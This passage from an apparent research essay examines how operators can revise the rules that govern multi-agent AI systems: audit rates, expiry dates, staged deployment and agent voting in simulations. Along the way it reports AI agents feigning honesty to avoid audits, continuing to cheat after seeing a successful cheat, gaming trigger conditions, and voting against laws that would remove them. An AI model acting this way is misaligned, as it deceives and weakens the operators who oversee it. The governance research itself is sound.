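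A further objection is that few governance problems have such a solution. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a vote can have three or more possible winners and voters may rank them in any order, honest voting is always best under a deterministic rule only if the rule lets a single voter decide. A suspension threshold has no obvious incentive-compatible version either. Harmful agents gain by looking honest, so the operator still needs audits that reveal what they did.

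### Planning for revision

A designer can also accept that any setting will eventually be wrong and decide in advance how to replace it. This doesn't require forecasting how agents will change. The main objection is that revision happens only after something has gone wrong, and that every new rule may provoke a new response from agents.

Reid and colleagues say they do not make policy recommendations, but they list "selected controls" for organisations that deploy agents, and several allow for revision. They suggest updating evaluations periodically because the agents in an environment change. An agent that passed its tests in a booking market with a handful of other agents might face dozens of competitors with new strategies six months later. They also suggest measuring each agent against its own earlier behaviour, a baseline that does not go out of date when the market changes.

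A designer could give a calibrated setting an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it using new data. Reid and colleagues propose a similar time limit for agents, under which an agent shuts down automatically if its supervisor is gone. How soon a setting should lapse depends on how often agents change. In the sample that Chauvin and colleagues followed, the model behind an interface apparently changed 0.86 times a year on average. If changes occur independently at this rate, a population on a single interface has an 80% chance of staying unchanged for about 95 days. For seven agents on seven different interfaces, that period falls to about 14 days. Many such changes do not affect behaviour, so a lapse should trigger a check of recent data, but not necessarily a new calibration.

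*Staged deployment.* Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and a limited range of actions, then adding complexity as confidence in the controls grows. Each stage should last long enough for agents to adapt, and the planner's eight-step tax year was too short for that. Small trials can also miss problems that appear only in larger groups. In the earlier delegation example, leaders had no reason to exploit members of a group of 15 but did in a group of 16, so a trial with ten agents would not have revealed the problem.

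An operator could audit at 12.5% in normal times and fall back to a more conservative 25% when a monitor raises an alarm or the calibration expires. Compared with auditing at 25% throughout, this saves 0.5 per trade until the population shifts and costs an extra 1.5 per trade from the shift until the alarm, so it is cheaper if the period before the shift is more than three times as long as the detection delay. False alarms reduce the saving because the operator pays for the higher rate while investigating.

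Reid and colleagues describe a similar control for shared resources, in which software slows agents or pauses the whole system when total use passes a limit. They advise hiding the trigger conditions so that agents cannot game them, which conflicts with Lucas's advice to explain policies. Hiding a trigger makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder to simulate how agents behave near the trigger.

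Restoring an earlier rule may not restore the earlier behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a successful cheat kept cheating on new problems. An organisation that runs every agent can also restore the agents from saved checkpoints, which Reid and colleagues recommend for long tasks. A marketplace operator can restore only the rule, because the agents belong to others. Reid and colleagues add that, on the open internet, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure.

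*Rule changes as experiments.* Törnberg argues against assuming that a rule will work as intended, because participants adapt and develop informal practices around it. He proposes testing rules on matched populations of agents, with models, tasks and resources held roughly constant, and revising the rules based on the results. AI agents suit this method better than people because researchers can copy them and run the copies under different rules. His article reports no experiments. He has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that keeps its rules in numbered, machine-readable versions and logs every decision publicly, so an observer can tell which version was in force when a problem began.

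Holding the models constant shows the rule's effect only in that population. To find out whether a rule will keep working after turnover, researchers would have to vary the population as well and check whether the rule's effect changes. The earlier trial needed about 16,000 audited interactions to distinguish a harm rate of 5% from one of 6%, but detecting a one-percentage-point difference in the rule's effect between two populations would take about 64,000, because there are four groups to compare and each must be twice as large.

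### Rules revised by the governed

Agents could also revise the rules, since they may notice a change before an operator does. In one version of *LLM Economist*, workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to replace the planner with a challenger. Candidates publish their reasoning and proposed taxes before the vote. Karten and colleagues say that this turnover "stabilizes long-run outcomes and mitigates the Lucas critique", because the rules can evolve with the economy.

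Voting lets the rules follow behaviour, but voters choosing between two tax plans still have to predict how people will respond to a new policy, which is the difficulty the Lucas critique describes. The results do not look especially stable either. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good policy was adopted and drifted while a poor one was in place. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

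The experiment also did not test a changing population. Karten and colleagues drew the workers' skills once per run and then held them fixed, and every worker ran on the same model throughout, so only the planner changed. To test robustness, they could have replaced half of the workers partway through and compared an elected planner with a permanent one.

GovSim-SelfGovern, the fishery simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gives agents more control by letting them write their own laws as computer code. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that avoided starvation was 22.5 percentage points higher if they could pass laws. The gain was only 2.5 points, or one group out of 40, when the lake could not feed everyone. There was no gain in an intermediate version, in which the lake could just about support five agents.

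This comparison varies the environment rather than the population. Agents could starve or go into exile, but the design included no newcomers. The study does cover eight populations in the sense that it used eight models and ran each group on one of them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking helped groups on five of the models and hurt those on one. Some of this variation may be chance, because each model had only five runs with lawmaking and five without, but the results are not evidence that self-government works equally well for all populations.

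A more informative comparison used the same models with and without extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Under the same voting procedure, groups facing fatal scarcity passed 10.6 laws per run with extended reasoning and 3.7 without it, and the share of groups that avoided starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. A developer could turn on extended reasoning in a live system, so the success of self-government can itself depend on which agents are present and how they are configured.

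Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start also raised the share to 27.5%. The lake's sustainable catch eventually fell 7 units per round short of what five agents needed, so the reserve could have covered the gap for all 12 rounds. Most groups still failed. They overfished about as much as groups without a reserve, and only about a third of them had anyone left at the end. Agents also had to pass a law before spending any of the reserve, a step that an automatic fallback would avoid.

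Voting is also a poor way to update rules that restrict the voters. Under fatal scarcity, agents named for removal voted for the law 6% of the time, and even those it would have spared supported it only 18% of the time. If harmful agents grew from 10% to half of a marketplace, they could block any majority vote to tighten the suspension threshold when the operator most needed it. An operator could let agents vote on matters such as catch limits while keeping control of suspensions. Törnberg similarly wants humans to keep authority over collective goals and acceptable risks, and to let agents decide how to pursue those goals.
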